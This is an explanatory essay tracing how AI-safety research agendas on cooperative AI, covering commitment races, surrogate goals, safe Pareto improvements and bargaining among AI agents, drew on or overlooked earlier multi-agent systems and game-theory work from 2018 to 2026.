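Safety researchers heard a version of the complaint before they published their main agendas. In 2018 David Manheim, a policy researcher, wrote a forum post about failures that arise when several AI systems each pursue their targets too hard. One reader welcomed the post because, as far as they knew, few people had explored this setting. The reader also asked how it related to existing academic research, since its coordination failures looked like a large Prisoner's Dilemma. Manheim replied that mapping the many connections would take another paper, and he was unsure how useful that would be for applied work. The reader answered that anyone who built on the post would have to search the literature anyway or would end up repeating existing work. They thought that finding about twenty review papers would take tens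 of hours and provide most of the benefit.

Manheim listed public policy, economics, law, business, biology and several social sciences as fields that had studied cooperation. He did not mention multi-agent systems, where researchers had worked on programs with conflicting goals since at least 1985. Still, a few forum comments are weak evidence about a whole community. The agendas of 2020 are better evidence because their authors had time to search the literature and published long reference lists.

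### Why machines might bargain differently

Clifton's January 2020 agenda calls for new theory mainly because programs that can rewrite themselves or show others their code may be able to make firmer commitments than people can. Computers could also carry out contracts automatically. These abilities would strengthen both treaties and threats, since each works only if the other side believes it.

A threat works only if the target believes it. Suppose a threatener demands resources from a target it will meet only once, and the target refuses. Carrying out the threat would now leave the threatener worse off, because the target has already chosen. A rational threatener would therefore back down, and a target who foresees this will refuse. Game theorists call this outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is still its best reply at every later stage of the game.

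Clifton lists several ways this reassuring result can fail. A threatener that expects further encounters may carry out a threat to build a reputation. It may also commit itself beforehand, by removing the option to back down or making that option worse for itself. And people often punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people typically refuse unfair offers. An AI might acquire the same habit by training among other agents, or a human overseer might bring it into the negotiation.

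Machines might also find it harder than people to make credible threats and commitments. People have evolved signals, such as visible anger, that can make a threat convincing, and machines have no equivalent. Others can trust a program's commitment only if they can interpret the program. Clifton therefore asks whether AIs that are becoming harder to interpret would make commitments early, while their overseers can still check them. Even full access to the code may not be enough. If two robots play a Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons, each may read the other's program and still not know whether the other's arm will press the button that the program selects. The proofs about program equilibrium assume that players always do what their programs select.

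Many of these AIs would act on people's behalf. An opponent could then threaten either the AI's own resources or something its owner values for its own sake. Clifton thinks the second kind of threat might be much worse, and looks for ways to steer threats towards lower stakes. One way is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless target meant to draw threats away from what the agent values.

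### Races to commit

If a commitment forces the other side to give way, each side wants to commit first. Clifton calls this a commitment race, a term from a 2019 forum post by the safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and models it as a game of Chicken. A player dares by committing to carry out a threat unless the other side meets a demand, and yields by making no such commitment.

If an agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other has already committed, its expected payoff from the Chicken table is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 for committing and −0.05 for not committing. Committing is better whenever the agent puts that chance below 10 per cent. But if the other agent makes the same calculation at the same time, both commit and each gets −10. An agent could reduce this danger by waiting until it knows more, but waiting gives the other time to commit first, so both have an incentive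 to act on poor information.

Openness makes such commitments more effective, because the other side has to see them for them to work, but it can also help prevent them. A country that watches a rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device, and can respond before the device is ready. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger and suggests studying past mutual inspection schemes, such as the Treaty on Open Skies, under which member states let each other fly over their territory.

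Human societies have gained a great deal from stronger commitments, since enforceable contracts made long-distance and long-term trade easier. But the law does not enforce every commitment. Clifton points out that someone who makes a threat usually cannot ask the authorities to jail them for failing to carry it out. AIs that could bind themselves by technical means could make commitments that courts now refuse to enforce.

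An agent that suspects its picture of the world leaves out something important has reason not to adopt a plan it can never revise, and this might slow the race. Clifton knows of no decision theory for agents that may later think of possibilities they had never considered, so it is unclear how cautious a rational agent should be. Clifton also warns that research on commitment could do harm by making threats more effective or by encouraging people to apply idealised models naively, as some strategists allegedly did in the Cold War.

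### Settlements that both sides would accept

Private information can prevent a settlement even if both sides would lose from a fight. Clifton cites a 2011 result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about countries that know their own strength but not their opponent's. A settlement that always avoids war has to satisfy each country even when that country is as strong as it could be, and this is possible only if war would be destructive enough.

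Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Evenly matched countries each win half the time, and a strong country beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time. A strong country does not know its opponent's strength, so it expects to win 65 per cent of the time. If war costs each side 1, a strong country will refuse any settlement worth less than 6.5 − 1 = 5.5. Two strong countries would therefore need 11 between them, more than the territory is worth. Offering more to a country that says it is strong doesn't help, because weak countries would say so too. If war costs each side 2, a strong country will accept 4.5, and an even split keeps the peace. The threshold is a cost of 1.5 each, at which a strong country will accept exactly half.

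The result assumes that both countries know what war would cost and agree on how strength affects the chance of victory. If they disagree, they first have to bargain over the estimates. Clifton suggests asking a trusted third party to make the estimates, but notes that this raises the question of what would make a third party trustworthy to both countries.

Clifton's own sketch, called "careful commitments", addresses the commitment race. Each agent commits to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize. To find a split that both would prefer to a race, Clifton compares possible splits with the equilibrium of Chicken in which both agents choose at random. In that equilibrium they crash one time in a hundred, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. A fair lottery over who yields prevents the crash and raises each agent's expected payoff to 0, so both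 should prefer it.

Both agents gain from the lottery only if it is nearly fair. If the first agent wins with probability w, it expects 2w − 1 and the other expects 1 − 2w. Both exceed the −0.1 that each expects in the random equilibrium only if w is between 0.45 and 0.55. If a crash gives each agent −1,000 instead of −10, each expects −0.001 in the random equilibrium, and w has to be between 0.4995 and 0.5005. By this measure, the agents gain less from agreement as crashes become worse. Clifton concedes that it is not straightforward to say what players should expect from a game with three equilibria. An agent confident of committing first expects 1 and will refuse a fair lottery, so the sketch works best for agents that see no advantage in racing to commit.

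The scheme also fails if the agents calculate the split differently. Suppose two AIs can share a computer for 10 hours, but neither can use it unless they agree. Each hour is worth 1 to the first AI and 2 to the second, and the second can use at most 7.5 hours. Clifton lists four rules they might use to divide the time, and each gives a different answer.

| Rule | What it looks for | Value to first AI | Value to second AI |
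|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The highest product of gains | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | An equal fraction of the most each could have gained | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Egalitarian | The highest gain for whoever gains less | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Utilitarian | The highest total | 2.5 | 15 |

If the first AI follows the egalitarian rule and the second follows the Nash rule, they demand 6.7 and 5 hours respectively. These demands total more than 10 hours, so both would carry out their threats even though each thinks its own demand is fair. Clifton therefore suggests that agents could commit to a bargaining procedure instead of a single split. One candidate is Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, whose outcome approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient.

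Clifton describes how developers might apply such a rule to AIs that learn by trial and error. They would agree on a rule, find the pair of strategies that scores highest under it, and deploy that pair. Each AI would then watch for cheating, for example by comparing the other's actions with the agreed strategy, or its own rewards with those it should have received. An AI that detected cheating would switch to a strategy that punishes the other. The harshest punishment holds a cheater to its lowest possible payoff forever. This deters cheating if each AI can see everything the other does, but a single false alarm would end cooperation permanently. Clifton considers this punishment extremely dangerous and suggests more forgiving ones, similar to tit for tat.

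### What Clifton cited

Most of the sources for these ideas are economists and scholars of international relations, including Nash, Rubinstein, Schelling, Fearon and Powell. But Clifton also writes that multi-agent AI is not a new field, and cites some of its work. Clifton explains Tennenholtz's program equilibrium in full. In discussing coercive threats, Clifton cites *Commitment and Extortion*, a paper that Paul Harrenstein, Felix Brandt and Felix Fischer presented at AAMAS in 2007. The reference list also includes two more recent AAMAS papers on learning agents, and a footnote compares one of them with a similar method that Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser published in 2010.

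Even the online version of the list, which includes a few works from 2021, contains nothing by Rosenschein, Zlotkin, Kraus, Jennings, Sandholm, Wooldridge or Shoham. These researchers did the most to develop negotiation, contracts and social rules for programs with different owners. Clifton proposes to build on the study of cooperation among "humans and human societies", which leaves out decades of research on cooperation among machines.

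How much this matters depends on the problem. Clifton credits the inventors of the Nash solution and alternating offers. Kraus and Wilkenfeld had adapted alternating offers for programs by 1991 and later built an automated negotiator for crises, so their models would have been a useful starting point. But Kraus and Wilkenfeld assumed that something forces both sides to carry out an agreement, and one of Clifton's main questions is whether AIs could count on this.

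The omission of Sandholm and Lesser is more serious. Clifton asks which features of stronger commitment lead to good outcomes. Sandholm and Lesser had proved that, under broad conditions, two parties both do better with a contract that either can leave for a fee than with any fully binding contract. Their result depends on someone collecting the fee, so it would not settle the question for AIs that no court controls. But it shows that the strongest commitment need not be the best, even when neither side makes threats.

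Clifton's agenda also leaves out an early precedent for its discussion of agents that reason alike, the work of Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein in the 1980s on cooperation between programs that share a decision procedure. The agenda discusses a game in which Douglas Hofstadter asks twenty people to choose separately between adding $2 to everyone else's payoff and adding $5 to their own. If all choose the first option, each receives $38, and if all choose the second, each receives $5. Anyone who switches alone to the second gains $5, but a participant who expects the others to reason the same way may treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Clifton considers whether AIs could cooperate on this basis, even with distant agents they can never contact.

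These gaps support the charge of missing citations but not of rediscovery. Clifton mostly lists questions and does not present bargaining theory or program equilibrium as new. In the footnotes, Clifton traces the idea behind surrogate goals to a 1990 paper by Werner Raub on how players can get better outcomes by changing their preferences.

### Four capabilities for cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues finished *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in December 2020, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They organise the subject around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each after the first can solve a problem that the earlier ones may leave unsolved.

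Understanding means predicting what others will do, often by learning what they want. In one example, two researchers each choose between topics C and D. The first only wants to work on the same topic as the second, while the second prefers C whatever happens. If both choose C, each gets 1. But if the first thinks the second is equally likely to choose either topic, the first expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D. The first then chooses D and gets 0, while the second, alone on C, gets 0.5. The first would have chosen C if they had known the second's preference.

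Communication helps when knowing each other's preferences is not enough. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets −1.2, and one who hunts a hare gets 0, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only if a hunter is at least 55 per cent sure that the other will join in. A hunter can give the other this confidence by announcing "stag", because a hunter whose announcement is believed also wants to carry it out. This fails in Chicken because both drivers want to announce that they will drive straight on, and either can pretend not to have heard the other.

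Commitment can settle such cases, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it works if it is conditional. When one player is bound to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other must choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and prefers cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish commitments that one party can make alone from those that need everyone's consent, and think that conditional commitments of the first kind are powerful but hard to construct. Several of them together can work like a joint agreement. Under one plan, for example, each US state would promise its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states did the same.

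Institutions are the rules and norms that make the other capabilities work. An institution can help by making the players meet again. In Dafoe and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and one defection ends cooperation for good. Defecting now yields 1.5 in total, while continued cooperation yields an expected total of 1/(1 − δ), so cooperation is the better choice whenever δ is above one third.

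Cooperative skills can also serve coercion. Understanding others reveals their weaknesses, and a device that makes promises credible can do the same for threats. Cooperation within a group can also harm outsiders, as when bidders in an auction collude. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large and widespread improvements in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out between rivals, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They cite nuclear weapons, which made nuclear-armed states more careful with each other.

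A commitment race is a counterexample to the cancelling argument. If two drivers both become better at making irrevocable commitments, neither gains an advantage, but they are more likely to crash. Dafoe and colleagues partly answer this by asking whether commitments that need everyone's consent favour cooperation over coercion. A driver would not sign a contract that forced it to swerve every time, so there would be fewer races if all strong commitments needed consent. But it would be difficult to stop an AI from binding itself by other means.

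### An "independent bet" on cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues review multi-agent research at length and cite all seven researchers missing from Clifton's list. They cite Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* in five places, including their discussions of negotiation and mechanism design. They also acknowledge that Sarit Kraus organised the study of cooperation in 1997 along dimensions they reuse, such as how far interests conflict, how many agents are involved, and whether the agents are people or machines.

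"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" calls the field an "independent bet" and not just a new name for existing fields. The bet is that researchers from different fields would have productive conversations if they shared a goal and a vocabulary, and that these conversations were not happening. The paper proposes including political scientists, biologists and others outside AI. Because the bet is about how researchers organise their work, a list of older results cannot refute it. A better test is whether the new field produces results that the older ones would not have reached separately.

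They also say, more specifically, that Cooperative AI will differ from multi-agent research by turning away from games of pure conflict and towards social dilemmas. Their citation count, which relied on keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", only partly supports this.

| Field of the citing papers | Share of multi-agent citations that went to pure conflict |
|---|---|
| Machine learning, including reinforcement learning | About 10–15% |
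| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

Multi-agent researchers therefore had much less to turn away from than machine-learning researchers. The count is a better argument for changing machine learning than for founding a field separate from multi-agent systems.

Dafoe and colleagues make a stronger argument about timing. They write that progress in multi-agent systems had been slow in some areas because the problems are hard. They cite a 2003 roadmap to support the long-standing view that systems open to many kinds of agents would need agents that learn. By 2020, machine learning had advanced greatly in language, vision and games, so researchers had new methods to apply to the old problems. They also want the work to start early, because a poor convention may be difficult to change once many AIs follow it.

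Comparing the two reference lists with the older results shows how differently the agendas treated the field.

| Older work | In Clifton's list | In Dafoe and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| The Contract Net | No | Yes |
| *Rules of Encounter* | No | Yes |
| Kraus on negotiation | No | Yes |
| Shoham and Tennenholtz on social laws | No | Yes |
| Conitzer and Sandholm on optimal commitment | No | Yes |
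| Tennenholtz on program equilibrium | Yes | Yes |
| *Commitment and Extortion* | Yes | No |
| Sandholm and Lesser's 2001 paper on exit fees | No | No |
| Rosenschein and Genesereth on deals | No | No |
| Joint intentions, SharedPlans and STEAM | No | No |

Dafoe and colleagues' paper lists many older works but gives little detail about most of them, citing them in groups after a general statement. A reader learns that *Rules of Encounter* concerns automated negotiation, but not that allowing some kinds of deal removes the reason to lie. That result would be more useful to someone designing a negotiating AI than the reference alone.

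Dafoe and colleagues don't cite the earlier work on teamwork, though it bears on problems they discuss. They ask how many levels of "I know that you know" people need in order to coordinate, and suggest that two or three may be enough in practice. Levesque and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 1990, when they defined joint commitment through mutual belief and then had to explain how agents could reach that belief. The section on communication discusses shared vocabularies between machines but doesn't cite KQML or FIPA, whose history shows how a common language can split into dialects.

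The safety researchers did not always cite each other either. Dafoe and colleagues do not cite Clifton's agenda, although it had appeared eleven months earlier and covers credible commitment and bargaining in more detail. Dafoe and colleagues had written a first draft in August 2019, so the two projects developed at the same time.

### The dispute over neglect

Dafoe and colleagues mention one safety agenda, Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020), in a footnote that describes it as recent work partly emphasising cooperation. Critch had earlier proved the theorem about cooperation between programs that do a limited search for proofs. ARCHES sorts problems by how many people and how many AI systems are involved, from one of each to many of each. Most work on alignment concerns one person and one AI. Critch and Krueger argue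 that methods for that case will not be enough when many people with different interests rely on many AIs.

In 2021 Critch went further and accused the communities around AI safety of a systematic bias toward neglecting situations with many people and many AIs, and questions of power more generally. Critch thought fear of manipulation was partly responsible, because people who associated politics with manipulation avoided politics, and then also avoided thinking about how powerful parties bargain.

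Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had combined two separate subjects: bargaining between AIs that represent different people, and choosing one's actions according to who would gain power from them. Christiano agreed that safety researchers gave less attention to the second, and defended this as a decision to look for outcomes that benefit everyone. On bargaining, Christiano estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of NeurIPS 2020 papers concerned several AIs, compared with roughly 10 to 20 per cent of work in the safety community.

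Critch accepted that safety researchers did better than the average machine-learning researcher, but thought they should be compared with the people who will shape the future, who are unusually skilled at gaining and using power. Critch wanted safety researchers to understand bargaining as well as those people do. Another participant illustrated the gap with a search of the forum for "confidence-building measures", the steps that rivals take to reassure each other before a crisis. The search had found only five results, two of them incidental.

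Christiano's percentages were rough impressions of how much attention the subject received. They don't measure knowledge of earlier research, since a community could spend a fifth of its time on bargaining between AIs without knowing the existing work on it. The comparison with NeurIPS also favored the safety community. The whole AAMAS conference is about interaction between agents, and its researchers had been publishing on negotiation between self-interested programs for decades.

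## Joint work by safety researchers and computational game theorists, 2021 to 2024

On 4 May 2021, while AAMAS was meeting online, Allan Dafoe and several co-authors announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, in the journal *Nature*. The foundation grew out of the 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues and started with $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit. At AAMAS that week, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer presented a theory of how to make failed bargaining less destructive, which had begun as an idea inside a safety organisation.

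Conitzer had earlier worked with Tuomas Sandholm on automated mechanism design and optimal commitment. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave its first major grant, $500,000, to Conitzer's new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research promised another $3 million. The foundation's prospective trustees in 2021 included Dafoe and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Thore Graepel, a multi-agent researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2020 paper, joined the board later. The grants and board seats show that the communities were in contact, but the joint papers are better evidence of what each gained from the other.

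### Threats against a harmless target

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016. Tobias Baumann gave them their name in a 2017 post, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. To protect herself, Alice changes her goals so that she cares most about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so Bob threatens to make one instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

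Clifton put numbers on a similar case. A threatener demands resources from a target, whose payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Threaten | Do not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Refuse** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the threatener makes the threat and the target gives in. In another, the target would refuse, so the threatener makes no threat. If each side plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both lose. If this happens in 10 per cent of encounters and the target loses 10 each time, its average loss is 1 per encounter. The target avoids that entire loss if the threats are carried out against something it doesn't really value.

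The threatener has a reason to switch to the surrogate goal only if carrying out the new threat is slightly less bad for it than carrying out the original one. Clifton sets the threatener's payoff at −1.9 for carrying out the new threat, compared with −2 for the original. The agent that bargains for the target must still treat the loss as −10, so that it gives in exactly as often as before.

Even this small discount makes threats more attractive. If the target gives in with probability g, a threat against its true goal is worth 5g − 2(1 − g) to the threatener. This is positive when g exceeds 28.6 per cent. The threshold for the surrogate goal is 27.5 per cent, so a few threateners who would have held back will now make threats. If the target gives in 20 percentage points more often, it loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 and gains nothing.

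Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal that leaves threats as attractive as before, but concedes that this is difficult, since advances in mining, for example, might make platinum spheres easy to produce. If a surrogate goal made threats less attractive, threateners might punish agents for adopting it by harming what those agents really value.

Yudkowsky thought the idea failed for another reason. An agent that now truly cares about platinum spheres has a motive to protect them with a second surrogate goal, and then a third. Baumann replied that the agent could commit itself to keeping its new goals, though it isn't clear how. Clifton added that if each new goal has to be more tempting to threaten than the last, the agent may give away far more than it would with only one surrogate goal.

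### Two countries and a desert

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned surrogate goals into a general theory. In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each representative chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

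| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both representatives raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which resemble Chicken. If both countries demand the desert, they go to war.

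The parliaments could agree in advance that both will refrain, which is worth 1 to each. But if each expects the other to back down, each expects 2 and will reject the agreement. They could argue indefinitely about what would happen without an agreement, and each has reason to exaggerate its confidence.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution needs no forecast. The parliaments tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were war. They could write contracts that pay the representatives accordingly. The representatives then face this game:

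| Payoffs in the instructions | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the numbers from the top left of the first table, so the representatives have the same reasons to demand or refrain as before. But if both demand, the countries actually get 1 each, because neither has an army. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

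If the representatives would have gone to war with probability p, each country gains 4p on average. The parliaments don't have to know p, since the gain can't be negative. For instance, in the equilibrium where both representatives choose at random, each demands the desert one time in four and they fight one time in sixteen, so the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

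A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as its default play would. The certainty depends on two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such an action does not affect their choices.
- Once those actions are gone, they play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured. Formally, each player's payoffs must satisfy u = λu′ + c, with λ above zero.

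The second assumption is easier to doubt. Suppose Aliceland's representative demands the desert only because nobody will die. Bobbesia may then get 0 instead of 1, and the change is no longer safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss the related problem that people often choose an option because of its name or setting. They answer that the description of the game should include any context that matters, but their own model leaves it out.

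They do show that the two assumptions are compatible. Each representative could have a book with one page of instructions for every type of game. It would cross out the bad actions in a game, then follow the instructions on the page for the game that remains. Two games that differ only in labels lead to the same page, so such representatives satisfy both assumptions.

### Why the players would keep to it

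If Bobbesia alone disarms, Aliceland can take the desert. Each parliament's instructions must therefore depend on the other's, so Oesterheld and Conitzer use Tennenholtz's exact-copy program. If the two programs match, the representatives play the modified game. Otherwise, the program raises an army and demands the desert, which leaves the other country with at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can arise in a program equilibrium this way, as long as default play gives each player at least its threat point. Programs that search for proofs or simulate each other could also work.

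Sometimes only one player has to change its instructions. In another example, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. Player 2's robot manages a resource that both robots need. Player 1's robot gains by stealing from this resource whatever Player 2's robot does, so Player 2's robot guards it closely, and both robots work less efficiently. Player 1 can tell its robot never to steal, but to rate the projects as it would have if the resource were guarded. Player 2's robot then has no reason to guard the resource.

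| Projects chosen | With stealing and guarding | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots choose the first | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Player 1's robot chooses the first, Player 2's the second | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Player 1's robot chooses the second, Player 2's the first | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both robots choose the second | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both players gain in every row, even though Player 2 makes no commitment. A target that adopts a surrogate goal without the threatener's help aims for a similar result.

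Oesterheld and Conitzer also discuss earlier work by the economist Amartya Sen and Werner Raub's 1990 paper, which Clifton had named as a forerunner of surrogate goals. Raub's players escaped the Prisoner's Dilemma by giving their representatives new preferences, but they knew what would happen by default. The newer theory is meant for players who don't know the default outcome.

### Finding a safe improvement by computer

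To find a safe Pareto improvement, a computer first removes the actions that no representative would choose. It then has to match each remaining action with one from the original game so that no outcome gets worse for anyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such a match exists is NP-complete, even with two players. A fast method for this would also solve the problem of finding a copy of one network inside another, which is already known to be hard.

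The difficulty depends mainly on how many actions survive the first step. If the players have m actions between them and l survive, the search takes on the order of mˡ steps. For the desert, that is 8⁴ = 4,096 steps. With 40 actions, of which 20 survive, it is about 10³², far too many for any computer.

The problem becomes tractable if the representatives can first play a game with meaningless tokens. Each picks a token marked "demand" or "refrain", and a prior agreement fixes what they will really do for each pair of tokens. If both pick "demand", they might both refrain, or draw lots for the desert. A computer then only has to check whether any possible outcome is wasteful, which it can do quickly with linear programming. However, using tokens must not spoil the payoffs, as it would in Chicken, where drivers win admiration for taking a real risk and would win none for picking a token.

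The safety requirement can also rule out outcomes that would give both players more than they expect now. In one example, the representatives are equally likely to end at (4, 0) or (0, 4), so each player expects 2. Another outcome would give both players 3 for certain, but no safe Pareto improvement can guarantee it, because the player who would have received 4 would be worse off.

### Objections and replies

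A game can have several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. Suppose the unarmed countries could also settle a clash by letting Aliceland annex the desert peacefully. Aliceland would prefer this version and Bobbesia the original, so they would have to bargain again. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this but reply that a player can agree to whatever version the other side demands, provided that no further safe improvement is possible. For example, if peaceful annexation gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0, Bobbesia is still better off than in a war, which would give it −3.

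It was also unclear whether each player, acting on its own beliefs, would want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that can "renegotiate". Such a program works out the default outcome and, if it is wasteful, moves to one that is better for both sides. Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program. Each also does best to accept any renegotiated outcome that gives it at least the lowest payoff it could get in an efficient outcome. In Chicken that payoff is −1, for yielding to a driver who dares, so neither driver would face the −10 of a crash. But DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation guarantees nothing above this minimum.

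All these schemes require the other side to believe the instructions. Clifton expects that others will seldom be able to identify advanced AIs' goals easily, so the AIs will have to signal their goals through their actions. Baumann notes that an agent with a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, since anyone who learns of the goal can threaten it. It is therefore easier to announce the goal before adopting it. If Bob takes the announcement for a trick and threatens Alice's life anyway, she is no worse off than before. In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a further obstacle, because the two sides will rarely know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

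Instructions given to programs would be easier to believe if the programs could read each other's code. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* acknowledges the known risk that this openness also helps aggressive commitments.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, reduced what the players have to verify. The players commit in advance to particular actions for each outcome of a token game, and everyone can check afterwards whether they took those actions, without having to inspect a representative's goals.

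Later that year, in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players pay each other as well. In their version of Chicken, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede without payment, because swerving is always better. But if the tokens show that the first driver would dare and the second would swerve, the second can concede in return for a payment of 3.

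| Tokens chosen | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In randomly generated games, payments produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result, a safe improvement exists in almost every game except those of pure conflict.

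### Agents that learned to cooperate separately

Two companies that train negotiating AIs may never agree on a program or a set of instructions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses small learning agents to test what might happen when such systems meet. Its coauthors included Clifton and Dafoe, who had each led the writing of one of the two main agendas of 2020.

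The researchers trained agents on four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins each have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two have several, which favour different players. In the simpler of those two, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

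Three of the fairness principles Clifton compared give different results here. The utilitarian rule picks Bach, the egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky, and the Nash rule picks a coin toss, which gives the two players 3 and 1.5 on average. Two well-meaning developers could therefore build agents that aim for different outcomes.

Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. In one, called LOLA, each agent allows for how its own behaviour will change what the other learns. In the other, which resembles tit for tat, an agent learns to cooperate according to a chosen principle of fairness and punishes a partner it catches defecting. After training, the researchers paired agents from the same training run, and then from separate runs.

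In the Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the two games with competing outcomes, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones. For example, when one agent insists on Bach and the other insists on Stravinsky, both get 0. In the more complex game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

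The researchers then gave agents a list of acceptable principles. If a partner seemed to follow a different principle, the agent picked again from its list before considering punishment. In the concert game, coordination now failed only when the two lists shared no principle. But flexible agents can be exploited, because an agent that accepts two principles will follow whichever of the two a stubborn partner insists on. Each developer may therefore want the other's agent to be the flexible one, as each driver in Chicken wants the other to swerve.

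The experiment was far simpler than a negotiation between companies, since the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers supplied the lists of principles. Still, it isolated a problem that tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma miss. The Center on Long-Term Risk concluded that researchers should routinely test learning methods on agents from separate training runs.

The paper also makes better use of the older field than Clifton's agenda did. It compares the search for a shared principle with Rosenschein and Genesereth's model, in which each agent lists the deals it would accept. It cites Kraus, Shoham and Wooldridge, all missing from the agenda less than two years earlier. It also points out that the older research on automated negotiation had left open how agents bargain if their developers train them independently.

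### A game theorist's agenda

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld proposed developing the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. They argued that such agents differ in some ways from those game theory has traditionally studied, and that these differences bring opportunities as well as dangers. In a talk of the same title that December, Conitzer discussed "tragedies of algorithmic interaction" and how AIs' differences from people might help avoid them.

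Clifton had made much the same case for new theory three years earlier. The case is harder to attribute to ignorance of the older field when one of that field's leading researchers makes it. Game theorists were also citing safety researchers by this time. For example, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) cites both Baumann's post and Clifton's agenda.

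### Voting on a model's answers

Conitzer and others also criticized how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a scoring function learns to predict their choices, and training then steers the model towards answers with high scores. Because people disagree, the score has to combine conflicting preferences. Researchers in social choice theory, which covers voting and other collective decisions, studied this problem long before language models existed.

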